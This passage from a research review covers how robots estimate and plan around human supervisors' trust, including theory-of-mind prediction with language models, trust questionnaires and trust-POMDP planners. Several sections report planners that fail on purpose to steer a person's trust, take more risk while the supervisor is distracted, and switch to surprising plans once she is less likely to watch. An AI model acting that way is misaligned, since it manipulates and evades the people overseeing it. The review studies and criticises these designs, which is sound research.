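| GPT-4o | 0.470 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.554 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B before fine-tuning | 0.564 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after fine-tuning | 0.821 | 79% |

Some of the fine-tuned model's lead may come from learning how the labels were phrased. But it also helped on a real robot arm, where operators approved each predicted mission before the robot took over. Over five tasks with five trials each, operators spent 35 per cent less time steering with the fine-tuned model than with GPT-4o, and 40 per cent less than with Luna. Neither GPT model produced a usable prediction for the task of sweeping up rubbish. The fine-tuned model answered in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, while Luna took about 2 seconds and GPT-4o more than 3. The delay matters because many of the actions last only a few seconds.

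So data from the task still gave a large advantage over a 2026 general model. A stronger general model might narrow the gap, but Jia and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to write the labels. They acknowledge that their model has no calibrated confidence, so a robot can't tell when to rely on its predictions.

### What people usually do and what she will do

One check by Jia and colleagues shows that these predictions can depend very little on the individual. A version that saw only the opening moment of each action, with no movement to observe, scored 0.792 for the mission, and the full version scored 0.821. Most of the score therefore came from the scene and the completed steps. The model had mainly learned what people tend to do in a given scene, such as one with an apple beside a plate. This is useful until a supervisor does something unusual, which is when a robot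 most needs to model her in particular.

A language model can correctly identify a supervisor's beliefs and still fail to predict her actions. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested the two abilities separately. Several models correctly answered about 88 per cent of the questions about what a character was aware of, but did much worse at predicting what the character would do. Such a model might correctly answer that a drone supervisor thinks a sector is clear, then predict that she will keep searching it.

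The robot must also act on the prediction. *Position* (2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose suitable actions in response. It argues that benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares failing to act suitably on a correct prediction to predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors. Zhang and Soh's design avoids part of this problem because a separate planner chooses the action, but the planner still needs correct predictions of behaviour.

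Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, found the same weakness in 11 vision-language models, each tested in 200 trials. In a virtual room with two boxes, one agent knew which box held a reward and had to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Telling the models to consider the other agent's beliefs didn't reliably change their behaviour, and most couldn't even produce movements and glances that pointed consistently towards one box. A system with an explicit module for beliefs succeeded in every condition. All 11 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't apply to the largest ones. Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025), in *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on whether a robot should start an interaction. The model managed when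 the right action was clear but had difficulty when it had to weigh the person's situation against the robot's. A drone must make the same kind of judgement before it interrupts a busy supervisor.

### Language models inside a Bayesian calculation

The explicit module suggests using a language model for knowledge about people and Bayes' rule for inference. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* can use a language model to estimate P(action | goal, belief), the term that otherwise comes from the noisy-rationality formula. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of variables. It proposes a model of the person, which may include beliefs as well as goals, runs inverse planning on it and adjusts the model as needed.

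A language model could also suggest goals that the designer forgot. In the earlier example, a drone whose list of possible goals included only sectors A and B misread a supervisor who was heading for a charging station beyond A. Suppose a language model, given that the battery is low, assigns a probability of 0.4 to the station and 0.3 to each sector. Two steps towards A fit A and the station equally well, so Bayes' rule gives the station 0.57 and A 0.43. The drone should wait to see whether she flies past A.

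A program that does explicit inference would also handle both of Verma's changes. Suppose an observer thinks a robot's goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a step to the left is nine times as likely if the goal is on the left. If she sees the step, the program raises the probability she assigns to the left from 0.5 to 0.9. If she can't see it, the program leaves that probability at 0.5, and it doesn't use an unreadable label in the calculation. It also gives the same answer every time for the same inputs. But the program still needs what she can see as an input, and a language model that extracts this from a scene could get it wrong.

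The combination produces explicit probabilities, but they are only as accurate as its inputs. If the language model assigns too much probability to the actions it links with each goal, the program will become overconfident, just as it does when its designer sets *β* too high. This is a realistic danger, because text-davinci-003's predictions in the living-room tests had a much narrower spread than people's actual ratings. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* also picks the single best-supported hypothesis. A robot that needs to measure its uncertainty should keep the probabilities of the other hypotheses as well.

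Data from the supervisor can correct the language model's predictions. If the model predicts a 0.8 probability that she will check the images after a missed threat, the drone can treat this as four imagined checks and one imagined failure to check. If she then checks after only two of the next ten misses, the estimate falls to 6 out of 15, or 0.40. The designer has to decide how many imagined cases the prediction should count as. With 50 imagined cases instead of 5, the same ten observations would lower the estimate only to 0.70.

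## Whether the estimates measure trust

A drone may correctly predict that its supervisor will check the images after a missed threat, yet misjudge how much she trusts it. An estimate of trust therefore needs tests that a prediction of behaviour does not.

### What a valid measure has to do

An estimate should agree with other measures of the same person's trust. Researchers often report a correlation, which shows only whether two measures rise and fall together. A trust monitor also needs estimates at the right level. If a drone's estimates are 0.2 too high for every supervisor, they still correlate perfectly with the supervisors' actual trust, but the drone will calculate that a supervisor whose trust is exactly right overtrusts it by 0.2.

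The estimate should also differ from measures of other things, such as workload and mood. In the block-stacking experiment, for example, a sensor that responded only to workload could have seemed to measure trust. Researchers can detect this problem by varying the robot's reliability separately from the difficulty of the supervisor's own job, and by asking her to rate both her trust and her workload. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) models trust and workload as two hidden states of the same person. This is better than combining them, but researchers still need independent ratings to show that one state represents trust and the other workload.

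Predicting reliance in new situations is a harder test. If an estimate from daytime searches measures trust, it should help predict whether the supervisor will let the drone act on its own at night, once the program has allowed for the greater risk. Xu tested OPTIMo on the routes he had used to fit it, so his results can't show whether OPTIMo would pass this test.

A trust estimate should also work for new people. Guo and Yang tested this by leaving out one participant at a time, but all participants did the same task with the same drones, so the test doesn't show whether the estimate works for other tasks or robots. The pouring-task classifier may have been trained on samples from every person it was tested on, in which case its results don't show whether it works for new people.

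### Questionnaires, live ratings and behaviour

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* sorts existing measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones. Researchers can't interpret a pulse or skin reading as a measure of trust until they have compared it with self-reports or behaviour, so those two usually provide the ground truth.

Jian and colleagues' scale, published in 2000, is one of three especially well-known questionnaires. It has 12 statements about an automated system, some expressing trust and others expressing distrust, such as suspicion. Researchers usually reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12, which assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust.

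People filling in Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI estimate what percentage of the time a robot will show each quality on a list. A score of 80 per cent can't be compared directly with the accuracy of a detector that is right 80 per cent of the time, because the full list includes qualities such as friendliness. Someone who finds a detector accurate but unfriendly will give it a lower score without expecting more errors.

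Ullman and Malle built the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) from words that people associated with trust. People use it to rate separately how capable, reliable, sincere and ethical a robot is. Suppose a supervisor gives her drone 0.9 for the first two and 0.3 for the others because she suspects that it reports her mistakes to her employer. Her average is 0.6, the same as that of someone who has moderate doubts about everything, but the four separate scores distinguish them.

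Questionnaires can give different results because they measure different things. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) reviewed 63 recent studies and sorted 263 questionnaire items into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. Researchers also reword established scales to fit their own robots, or write new questions. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers use Jian's scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity.

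The HRI Scale Database (2024) can help researchers choose a questionnaire. It rates each one on whether its developers defined what they wanted to measure, wrote items that fit the definition and tested enough people. One criterion is ten people per item, or 400 people for a 40-item questionnaire. A good rating shows that the developers worked carefully, but the questionnaire can still perform badly with a robot or job they never considered.

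A single question may be enough to detect a sudden change in a busy supervisor's trust. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared Jian's scale, the MDMT and a single question in a scenario about COVID-19 triage, and found all three about equally sensitive to changes in trust. But the scenario contained distinct breaks in trust, so a single question could still miss slow changes. It also can't show which aspect of trust has changed.

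Live ratings record trust during the work, but having to rate her trust every 25 seconds may make a supervisor think more about the robot's faults. *Common (good) practices measuring trust in HRI* (2023) notes concerns about validity and positive bias in questionnaires, and says that researchers often add objective measures for this reason. But behaviour isn't a pure measure of trust either, since a soldier may send a robot to a bomb only because it is too dangerous for a person to go.

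Any ground truth with random errors also limits how well an estimate can appear to do. Under the standard assumption that the errors in two measures are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of measure 1 × consistency of measure 2)

Consistency here is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If a questionnaire has a consistency of 0.8 and a sensor has a consistency of 0.5, their correlation will be only about 0.63 even if both respond to exactly the same attitude. A modest correlation therefore does not prove that the sensor has failed. The correlation can also be high because both measures share the same bias, rather than because they measure trust.

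### Why reliance cannot reveal trust by itself

Lee and Moray found that operators were more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, meaning their confidence that they could do the job themselves. A simple version of this idea is:

P(reliance) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (trust − self-confidence)))

The number *k* sets how sharply the choice depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence. Suppose *k* is 10, one supervisor has trust of 0.6 and self-confidence of 0.5, and another has trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.7. The difference is 0.1 for both, so each leaves the drone to act with a probability of 0.73.

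If the drone is right 70 per cent of the time, the first supervisor undertrusts it by 0.1 and the second overtrusts it by 0.1. The first may need reassurance and the second a warning, but they behave identically. Another thousand decisions won't distinguish them, because the extra data only make the drone's estimate of the 0.1 difference more precise. Statisticians call this an identification problem, in which several sets of hidden values explain the same data equally well.

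The obvious remedy is to ask the supervisor how confident she is in her own skill. If she answers 0.7, and the drone already knows *k*, it can work out that her trust is 0.8. Events that affect only her trust or only her self-confidence also help. If a gust makes steering difficult and she then leaves more to the drone, a fall in her self-confidence is a good explanation. But this reveals only a change, so the drone still doesn't know whether it fell from 0.7 to 0.6 or from 0.5 to 0.4.

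A choice that doesn't involve the supervisor's own skill can show the missing level of her trust in the drone. Suppose she can give a job either to the drone or to another detector that she knows is right 70 per cent of the time. If she picks the drone when nothing else distinguishes the two, she presumably expects it to be right more than 70 per cent of the time, however good she thinks she is at the job.

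Williams, Yuh and Jain (a different Williams from the one behind the switched linear model) built a coupled model of trust and self-confidence with data from 340 participants. They treated the two as separate hidden variables, each either high or low, and estimated them from participants' own reports and behaviour. The reports distinguish cases that reliance alone cannot. But high and low are coarse categories. Trust of 0.6 and trust of 0.8 could both count as high, and then a drone with a reliability of 0.7 could not use the model to decide which supervisor to warn.

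Workload adds another unknown, because a program that allows for self-confidence but not for workload will still overestimate her trust during busy periods.

### Whether trust is one quantity

Even a perfect estimate of overall trust might not be enough to predict what a supervisor will do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked 400 people online whether to let a simulated drone choose where to go or to take control themselves and lose points. Half believed that another person was making the drone's choices, but the same software made them in both groups.

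Participants first watched the drone search for targets in different kinds of weather. In a thunderstorm, capable drones succeeded 66 per cent of the time and less capable ones always failed. Some drones tended to choose riskier locations with more targets, while others tended to choose safer ones. Participants then made decisions about two new tasks, mapping terrain and fighting fires, without seeing the results. Throughout, they rated the drone's capability, its tendency to take risks (which the researchers call its intention) and their overall trust.

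People's impressions of capability and risk-taking carried over differently from one job to another. Their ratings of capability changed less between searching and mapping, which both involve photography in bad weather, than between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of risk-taking changed less between searching and firefighting, where risk matters in both, than between searching and mapping. The differences were small but significant. A program that carries a single trust score from one job to the next can't reproduce this pattern.

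Among the people who knew they were working with a robot, higher ratings of capability and of risk-taking both went with higher reported trust:

trust = 0.21 + 0.42 × perceived capability + 0.18 × perceived risk-taking

The decision to delegate, by contrast, depended on whether the drone's risk tolerance matched the participant's. The table shows what the published formulas predict for a drone of medium capability (0.5), assuming no other differences between people or tasks.

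| Participant prefers | Drone seems | Predicted trust | Probability of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | Cautious (0.2) | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Safer option | Bold (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Riskier option | Cautious (0.2) | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Riskier option | Bold (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.77 |

A cautious participant should thus report more trust in the bold drone but delegate to it less. The trust formula exaggerates this contrast by an unknown amount because it has no term for the participant's own preference. A cautious person's trust may well not rise with the drone's boldness as average trust does.

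The comparison of models is firmer evidence. Xie and colleagues used two standard scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra variables. A model with only reported trust predicted delegation much worse than one that also included capability, intention and the participant's preference. But the part of reported trust that capability and intention couldn't explain still helped to predict delegation.

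The participants who thought they were working with another person reported more trust than the others (p = 0.01), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they delegated (p = 0.32). A difference in reported trust therefore does not always come with a detectable difference in reliance. In the Pepper study, however, reported trust and advice-taking fell together.

This was a survey with points at stake, and participants answered all three questions on similar sliders, so their answers may agree partly because of how people use sliders. Still, the result gives designers a good reason to treat capability and intention separately. If a supervisor takes over because she thinks the drone is too bold, better evidence of its accuracy won't address her reason. *Mortal vs. Machine* (2025) offers a two-factor questionnaire to show whether people reject a robot because of its performance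 or because its priorities clash with theirs.

### Trust as a belief about the robot

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust*, propose to work out trust from what the supervisor believes about the robot. They start with a contract, meaning a standard that she expects the robot to meet, such as making coffee without too much effort. She has several possible models of the robot in mind and gives each a probability. Her trust then rises with:

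P(contract met) = the sum, over all models, of P(contract met | model) × P(model)

In their example, the coffee powder is on a high shelf, and the supervisor has four possible models of the robot: it can reach the powder, it cannot get any, it has a device for high shelves, or it has to fetch powder from another office. Suppose she finds all four equally likely and thinks the robot would meet her standard with a probability of 0.9 under the first model, 0 under the second, 0.2 under the third and 0.1 under the fourth. The average is 0.30. If she then sees the robot reach the shelf by itself, only the first model remains and the average rises to 0.9.

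The theory calls her trust appropriate when her probability equals the robot's real probability of meeting the contract. If the robot actually needs the device, its real probability is 0.2, and she overtrusts it by 0.1. This puts both numbers on a common scale, because they are probabilities of the same event. It also shows which belief the robot should correct.

Treating trust as the probability that the robot will succeed is narrower than Lee and See's account, which describes trust as an attitude. A person may hold that attitude without a clear view of how likely the robot is to succeed. The theory allows the trust score to be any increasing function of the probability, so a questionnaire score of 0.6 could correspond to a probability of 0.4 or 0.8. Agreement with a questionnaire can therefore confirm that the score and the probability move in the same direction, but not the size of the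 gap between them.

Reliance follows from the value of each outcome. The supervisor accepts the robot's decision if:

P × value of success + (1 − P) × value of failure > −cost of refusing

Here P is the probability she assigns to the contract being met. If success is worth 10, failure −30 and refusing −2, she accepts when P is above 0.70. If refusing is worth −18, perhaps because she would struggle to do the job herself, she accepts when P is above 0.30. Lee and Moray's finding is consistent with this, since low self-confidence lowers the value of refusing. A robot that observes only her acceptance has the same identification problem as before.

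### Testing the theory of beliefs

In the first test, 42 people read about a robot and the situations it might be in. In one example, the robot had to enter a room, and a heavy object might be blocking the door. Participants answered five questions about trust, received information that made success either more likely or less likely, and answered the questions again. Total trust rose for 20 of the 21 people who received good news and fell for 17 of the 21 who received bad news.

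The average fall after bad news was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The published statistics suggest that the researchers compared the answers from before and after the news as if they came from separate groups of people. Such a test can easily miss a modest fall that most participants share.

One of the five questions, on how well participants could predict the robot's behaviour, also worked against the theory, because a robot that will certainly fail is very predictable. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that questionnaires should ask about the particular task. That would help, but if researchers choose which questions suit a theory after seeing the answers, they need to test it again with those questions fixed in advance.

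*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study, with 123 participants. The researchers took a 15-item questionnaire written for an aid that spots tanks and reworded it for robots. It has separate sections for what the robot does (performance), how it works (process) and why it was built (purpose). Participants imagined that they were advising their company on whether to buy the robot, then watched a video of it.

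In the performance scenario, trust rose when the robot lifted a heavy block and fell when it failed, as predicted. In the process scenario, the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl. It either took an accessible purple block or cleared away two red blocks to reach another purple one. Trust rose even when it cleared the red blocks first (p = 0.02). Zahedi and colleagues explain that participants also learned that the robot could do the job, and that this outweighed its odd method.

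The explanation is plausible, but it depends on the contract. Trust should rise if the contract is to fill the bowl and fall if it is to fill the bowl in the easiest way, so the theory makes a clear prediction only when the researchers know beforehand which standard each participant has in mind.

In the purpose scenario, the robot helped either the participant's friend or the friend's rival to win a block-stacking contest. When it helped the rival, trust fell only slightly, and not significantly. This may be because the questionnaire's items about purpose cover people's faith that the robot will complete its task, not whose side it is on. The small sample may also have contributed, since only 18 people saw this version. Still, those who saw the robot help the rival ended with significantly lower trust than those who saw it help the friend.

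Zahedi and colleagues also suggest that trust and distrust may need to be studied separately. They report that the three kinds of trust were highly correlated even when they tried to change only one. So the three kinds may lead to different decisions, as in Xie's experiment, and still be hard to separate with a questionnaire.

Both studies tested whether trust changes in the predicted direction when beliefs change, but neither compared a numerical estimate of trust with a participant's rating. The experimenters had told participants which robots or situations were possible, so they knew roughly what participants believed. A working drone would not have this information. It could ask its supervisor what she believes, or infer it from her movements as Brooks and Szafir did, but any error in that inference will carry over into its estimate of her trust.

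### What simulated supervisors can validate

Many researchers test trust models on simulated supervisors, whose trust they can set exactly. This is the only kind of test with a perfect ground truth. Researchers can use it to find mistakes in the code, learn how many observations a program needs, and measure what happens when the program's assumptions are wrong. A researcher who gave two simulated supervisors the levels of trust and self-confidence from the earlier example would soon find it impossible to tell them apart from their reliance alone.

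A simulated supervisor behaves as its designer thinks people behave. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) considers two models of how people respond to a robot's advice. In both, people with high trust follow the advice. People with low trust ignore it in the disuse model and do the opposite in the reverse-psychology model. *ToP-ToM* (2023) discusses how both models affect the way a trust-aware robot should act.

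A robot's estimate of trust depends on how it assumes a supervisor acts when her trust is low. Suppose a drone advises its supervisor to check a sector, and initially considers high and low trust equally likely. If her trust is high, she checks with a probability of 0.9. If it is low, the probability is 0.5 if she ignores the advice (disuse) and 0.1 if she tends to do the opposite (reverse psychology). After she has checked three times in a row, a program that assumes disuse gives high trust a probability of 0.85, while one that assumes reverse psychology gives it more than 0.99. Each program would do well on simulated supervisors who behave as it assumes, so only data from real supervisors can show which assumption is better.

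In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams of 2 to 10 agents. Kalluri compared the resulting correlations between trust and its causes, such as the robot's reliability, with those in a review of human studies by Hancock and colleagues. The simulated correlations fell within the published ranges for four of eight causes, and the causes ranked in nearly the same order of importance as in the review.

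This simulation was checked more than most, and it failed some of the checks. According to Kalluri, the review implies that failures lower trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it. In the simulation the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55, so successes raised trust more than failures lowered it. Kalluri suggests that the simulated teams kept repairing their trust after failures.

Trust was also highest in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team succeeded at only a third of its tasks. Kalluri concludes from this that a gap between trust and capability is a distinct warning sign. The distinction is sound, but the simulation can't establish it for people. It shows that the program's rules can produce high trust in a bad robot, which might equally be a fault in the rules. The paper also gives two sizes for Hancock's review, 69 studies and 142, so readers can't be sure exactly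 what the simulation was supposed to match.

Even if a simulation reproduced the average effect of reliability on trust, that would not validate estimates for individuals. The same average could come from supervisors who all react moderately, or from a mix of people who react strongly and people who hardly react.

### Comparing methods without a shared test

Published accuracy figures for trust estimates are almost impossible to rank. The pouring-task classifier chose between two movements, the driving classifier separated trust from distrust, and Guo and Yang's model estimated trust on a continuous scale. The studies also differed in their participants, robots, questions and proportions of each answer, so a better figure in one may only mean that its task was easier.

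In their 2022 survey of robots with a theory of mind, Gurney and Pynadath noted that researchers across the field don't test such systems consistently, partly because they lack a shared data resource. Kalluri made a similar complaint about simulations in 2026, noting that none of the recent trust models the paper discusses had been checked systematically against the averages from human studies.

Parts of a shared test exist. Zhang and Soh tested language models on an existing set of trust ratings, which other researchers could also use. The MultiPhysio-HRC recordings could help show whether a supposed trust sensor mainly responds to strain. Neither dataset contains everything needed to separate a supervisor's trust from her self-confidence and workload.

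A benchmark would need common rules about which inputs each program may use, as well as common data. Guo and Yang's comparison, for example, left out the interventions that OPTIMo was designed to use. A fair benchmark would run each program once with its usual inputs and once with only the inputs that all the programs share. It would also keep data from some participants and at least one whole task out of training, and ask participants about self-confidence and workload as often as about trust. A program that had only learned to recognise a busy supervisor would then score well on workload and badly on trust.

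## Planning robot behaviour around the supervisor's trust

A robot can use even a rough estimate of its supervisor's trust to plan its work. If it predicts that she will stop a risky action now but allow it after a few successes, it can leave that action until last. The same calculation can favour actions that mislead her, because the planner's reward depends on completing the task, whether or not the robot deserves her trust.

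### The trust-POMDP

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a planner for a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the person can let it continue, or stop it and pick up the object themselves. The planner is a POMDP in which the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, is the hidden part, so it is known as the trust-POMDP. The team earns these points:

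| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner also needs to know how trust changes and how it affects the person's decisions. Chen and colleagues learned both from 222 people online, who watched videos of the arm, decided each time whether to intervene, and rated their trust after every object. The first model is a straight line plus random variation:

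next trust = *a* × current trust + *b*

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the object and on what happened to it. Trust rose after a success, fell after a failure, and stayed the same or dropped slightly after an intervention.

The second model assumes that the person's trust determines how likely they think the arm is to succeed with each object. It then calculates how many points the person would expect if they let the arm continue:

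P(letting the arm continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−expected points))

Someone who thinks the arm has a 0.9 chance of succeeding with the glass expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points and lets it continue with a probability of 0.86. If they think the chance is 0.6, the expected points fall to −1.8 and the probability to 0.14.

The formula works less well when little is at stake. A person who is certain that the arm will succeed with a bottle expects 1 point, so the formula predicts that they will stop it 27 per cent of the time. For someone equally certain about the glass, it predicts only 5 per cent. The evidence for including trust in the model is also weak. The version with trust fit the data slightly better than the version without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4), but it had at least three more adjustable numbers.

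After each decision, the planner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's trust. It then uses the first model to adjust this belief for the outcome. To choose an action, it adds up the expected points, now and later, taking into account how the action will affect the person's later decisions. Chen and colleagues used a solver that works out in advance the best action for every possible belief. They estimate that the solver could handle a table with about nine objects.

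### Why the order matters

Suppose an arm that never fails has to clear one bottle, worth 1 point, and one glass, worth 3. The person always accepts the arm's help with the bottle. They stop it from taking the glass 90 per cent of the time if their trust is low and 30 per cent if it is high. Both are equally likely at first, so the planner expects them to stop it 60 per cent of the time. A success with the bottle makes their trust high, which reduces this to 30 per cent. The average scores are:

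glass first: 0.4 × 3 + 1 = 2.2

bottle first: 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1

Starting with the glass would reveal more about the person. If they stopped the arm, the probability that their trust was low would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But by then the glass would be off the table, and the information would not improve the plan.

The best order changes if the arm drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points:

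glass first: 0.4 × (−7.8) + 1 = −2.12

bottle first: 1 + 0.7 × (−7.8) = −4.46

The arm should now start with the glass, while the person is still wary enough to stop it. It could do even better by dropping the bottle on purpose. Dropping it scores 0 instead of 1, but if that makes the person's trust low, they will stop the arm from taking the glass 90 per cent of the time, and the average score is 0.1 × (−7.8) = −0.78.

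### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a planner that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. The arm never failed with either planner, although participants didn't know this. Among 201 people who watched videos online, the trust-POMDP earned significantly more points (p = 0.006). Participants stopped the arm from taking the can 54 per cent less often and the glass 31 per cent less often. With a real arm and 20 people, the advantage was larger (p = 0.004). Under the trust-POMDP, nobody stopped the arm from taking the can, and participants stopped it from taking the glass 71 per cent less often. The trust-POMDP had no access to participants' ratings of their trust.

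Much of the gain may have come from the order of the objects. In Chen and colleagues' sample run, the trust-POMDP clears the bottles first, then the can and finally the glass. A fixed rule to start with the safest object would do the same without estimating trust. Because the arm never failed, every intervention lost the team points. The experiments therefore show that a planner can prevent unnecessary interventions, but not that it would still allow necessary ones.

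Average trust rose by similar amounts with both planners. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so the other arm gained a lot of trust whenever a participant let it take the glass at the start. When they added this effect to the model, the planner moved the can up to second in the order.

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), an earlier version of the work, used data only from an arm that never failed. For the later version, the researchers collected data on failures and simulated an arm that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time. As in the invented example, the planner started with the glass. The researchers then added deliberate failure to the arm's available actions and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. With these changes, the planner tried the can first to test the person's trust. If the person let the arm continue,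 it dropped the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass. If the person intervened, their trust was already low, so the arm did not need to fail deliberately.

Over 10,000 simulated runs with no human participants, this planner scored −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for one that maximised trust. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs. Zhang and Soh later tried a similar tactic on people, using the robot that offered the scissors by the wrong end before it moved on to the knife.

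Chen and colleagues describe deliberate failure as a way to calibrate trust. It brings the person's trust closer to the arm's actual ability with the glass, but it also leads them to believe, wrongly, that the arm can't handle bottles. The planner can't account for this because it has only one trust score for the whole robot.

### Asking for help

A robot can also ask its supervisor to take over. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied when it should do so. In their simulation, a robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a supervisor watches through cameras and can interrupt to steer its arm with a joystick. The robot succeeds in 97 per cent of easy attempts and 75 per cent of hard ones, where an obstacle blocks the direct path. The team gets 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help, 0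 if the supervisor interrupts and −4 if the robot fails.

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model with two hidden levels of trust to data from 33 people. Supervisors nearly always let the robot attempt easy trials. They let it attempt 94 per cent of hard trials when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. When trust was low, a success in a hard trial raised it to high with a probability of 0.64, while a success in an easy trial did not raise it. Asking for help in a hard trial raised it with a probability of 0.13. The researchers suggest that people see a robot that asks as cautious, but the standard error of this estimate is 0.17, so asking may have no effect.

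The planner they built from this model never asks for help in easy trials. In hard trials, it asks unless the probability that the supervisor's trust is high exceeds 0.73. A calculation that considers only the current trial gives the same threshold, although the researchers explain the requests as a way to build trust. A hard attempt that the supervisor allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth 1.18 points if her trust is high and 0.54 if it is low. Asking earns 1 point, so an attempt is better when the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. The robot therefore asks mainly to avoid an interruption in the current trial.

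In a test with 18 new people, the median score was 84 with this planner and 69 with a robot that never asked (p = 0.0007). Participants also reported more trust in the robot that asked (50.7 compared with 44.9, p = 0.03). The difference in scores is larger than the model can explain. According to the researchers' figures, the robot that never asks averages 1.02 points per hard trial. The robot that asks would average only 1.18 even if every supervisor had high trust in it, which adds about 3 points over 20 hard trials. Some of the other 12 points may have come from supervisors who interrupted just before a failure. The model doesn't include this effect because it treats interruptions as equally likely whether or not the robot is about to fail.

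The study also tested whether its hidden variable measured trust. The estimated probability of high trust tended to rise with the supervisors' own trust ratings, which the program had not used. This is encouraging, but the estimates varied widely among people who gave middling ratings. Nobody gave a rating below 3 out of 10, so the test provides little evidence about supervisors who distrust the robot.

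### A supervisor with another job

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave the supervisor a second task, which was to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. People interrupted the robot less than in the earlier study, with a rate of 9.5 per cent compared with 17.3 per cent. Data from 11 people gave this formula for hard attempts:

P(letting the robot try) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)))

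Participants rated their trust on an 11-point scale. The program estimates the supervisor's engagement in her other task, on a scale from 0 to 10, from how well she tracks the ball. With trust at 7 and engagement at 9, she lets the robot try with a probability of 0.91. The probability falls to 0.67 if her engagement drops to 5, but only to 0.82 if her trust drops to 3 instead, so engagement affects her decision more than trust does in this model.

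Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude again that asking for help can increase trust. Their formula for a request in a hard trial is:

next trust = 0.92 × current trust + 0.52

This raises trust only if trust is below 6.5. Trust that starts at 7 falls to 6.96. Participants' average ratings were about 7, so a request would hardly have changed the typical participant's trust.

The resulting planner asks for help with hard objects if the supervisor's engagement with her other task is below 5. Above that, it asks only if her trust is low, and the more engaged she is, the less trust the robot needs before it tries alone. In a test with five people, it had a median score of 65.75 and 16 interruptions, compared with 57 and 23 for a robot that never asked. Five people are too few to show that the planner is better.

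Worryingly, the policy makes the robot most willing to try hard objects when the supervisor is absorbed in something else, even though it fails at a quarter of them. It does this because an uninterrupted attempt is worth 1.25 points and a request for help only 1. Whoever sets the penalty for failure therefore also decides how much risk the robot takes while nobody is watching. If a failure lost the robot 6 points instead of 4, the attempt would be worth 0.75, and the robot should always ask for help with hard objects.

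### When trust means not watching

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) build into the robot's planner the supervisor's decision, before each task, whether to monitor the robot. The more she trusts it, the less likely she is to monitor it. The robot can follow the plan she expects, called the explicable plan, or a more efficient one that would surprise her. If she sees a surprising plan, she may stop it, and she may trust the robot less.

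In their model, an explicable plan raises trust by one level each time. For a surprising plan, the probabilities are:

P(trust rises) = 1 − *m*

P(trust falls) = *m* × (1 − *s*)

Here *m* is the probability that she watches, and *s* is the probability that she still trusts the robot after what she sees. If she isn't watching, her trust rises because the robot has finished the job, no matter how it did so.

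Suppose the explicable plan has a cost of 10, the surprising one has a cost of 4, and a plan that she stops has a cost of 30. If her trust is low and she watches 80 per cent of the time, the surprising plan's average cost is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 24.8. If her trust is high and she watches 20 per cent of the time, it is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2. The robot should therefore follow the explicable plan until she trusts it, and then switch to the surprising one. In most of the researchers' tests with different settings, the planner did this, choosing the explicable plan at the lower two of four trust levels and the surprising one at the upper two.

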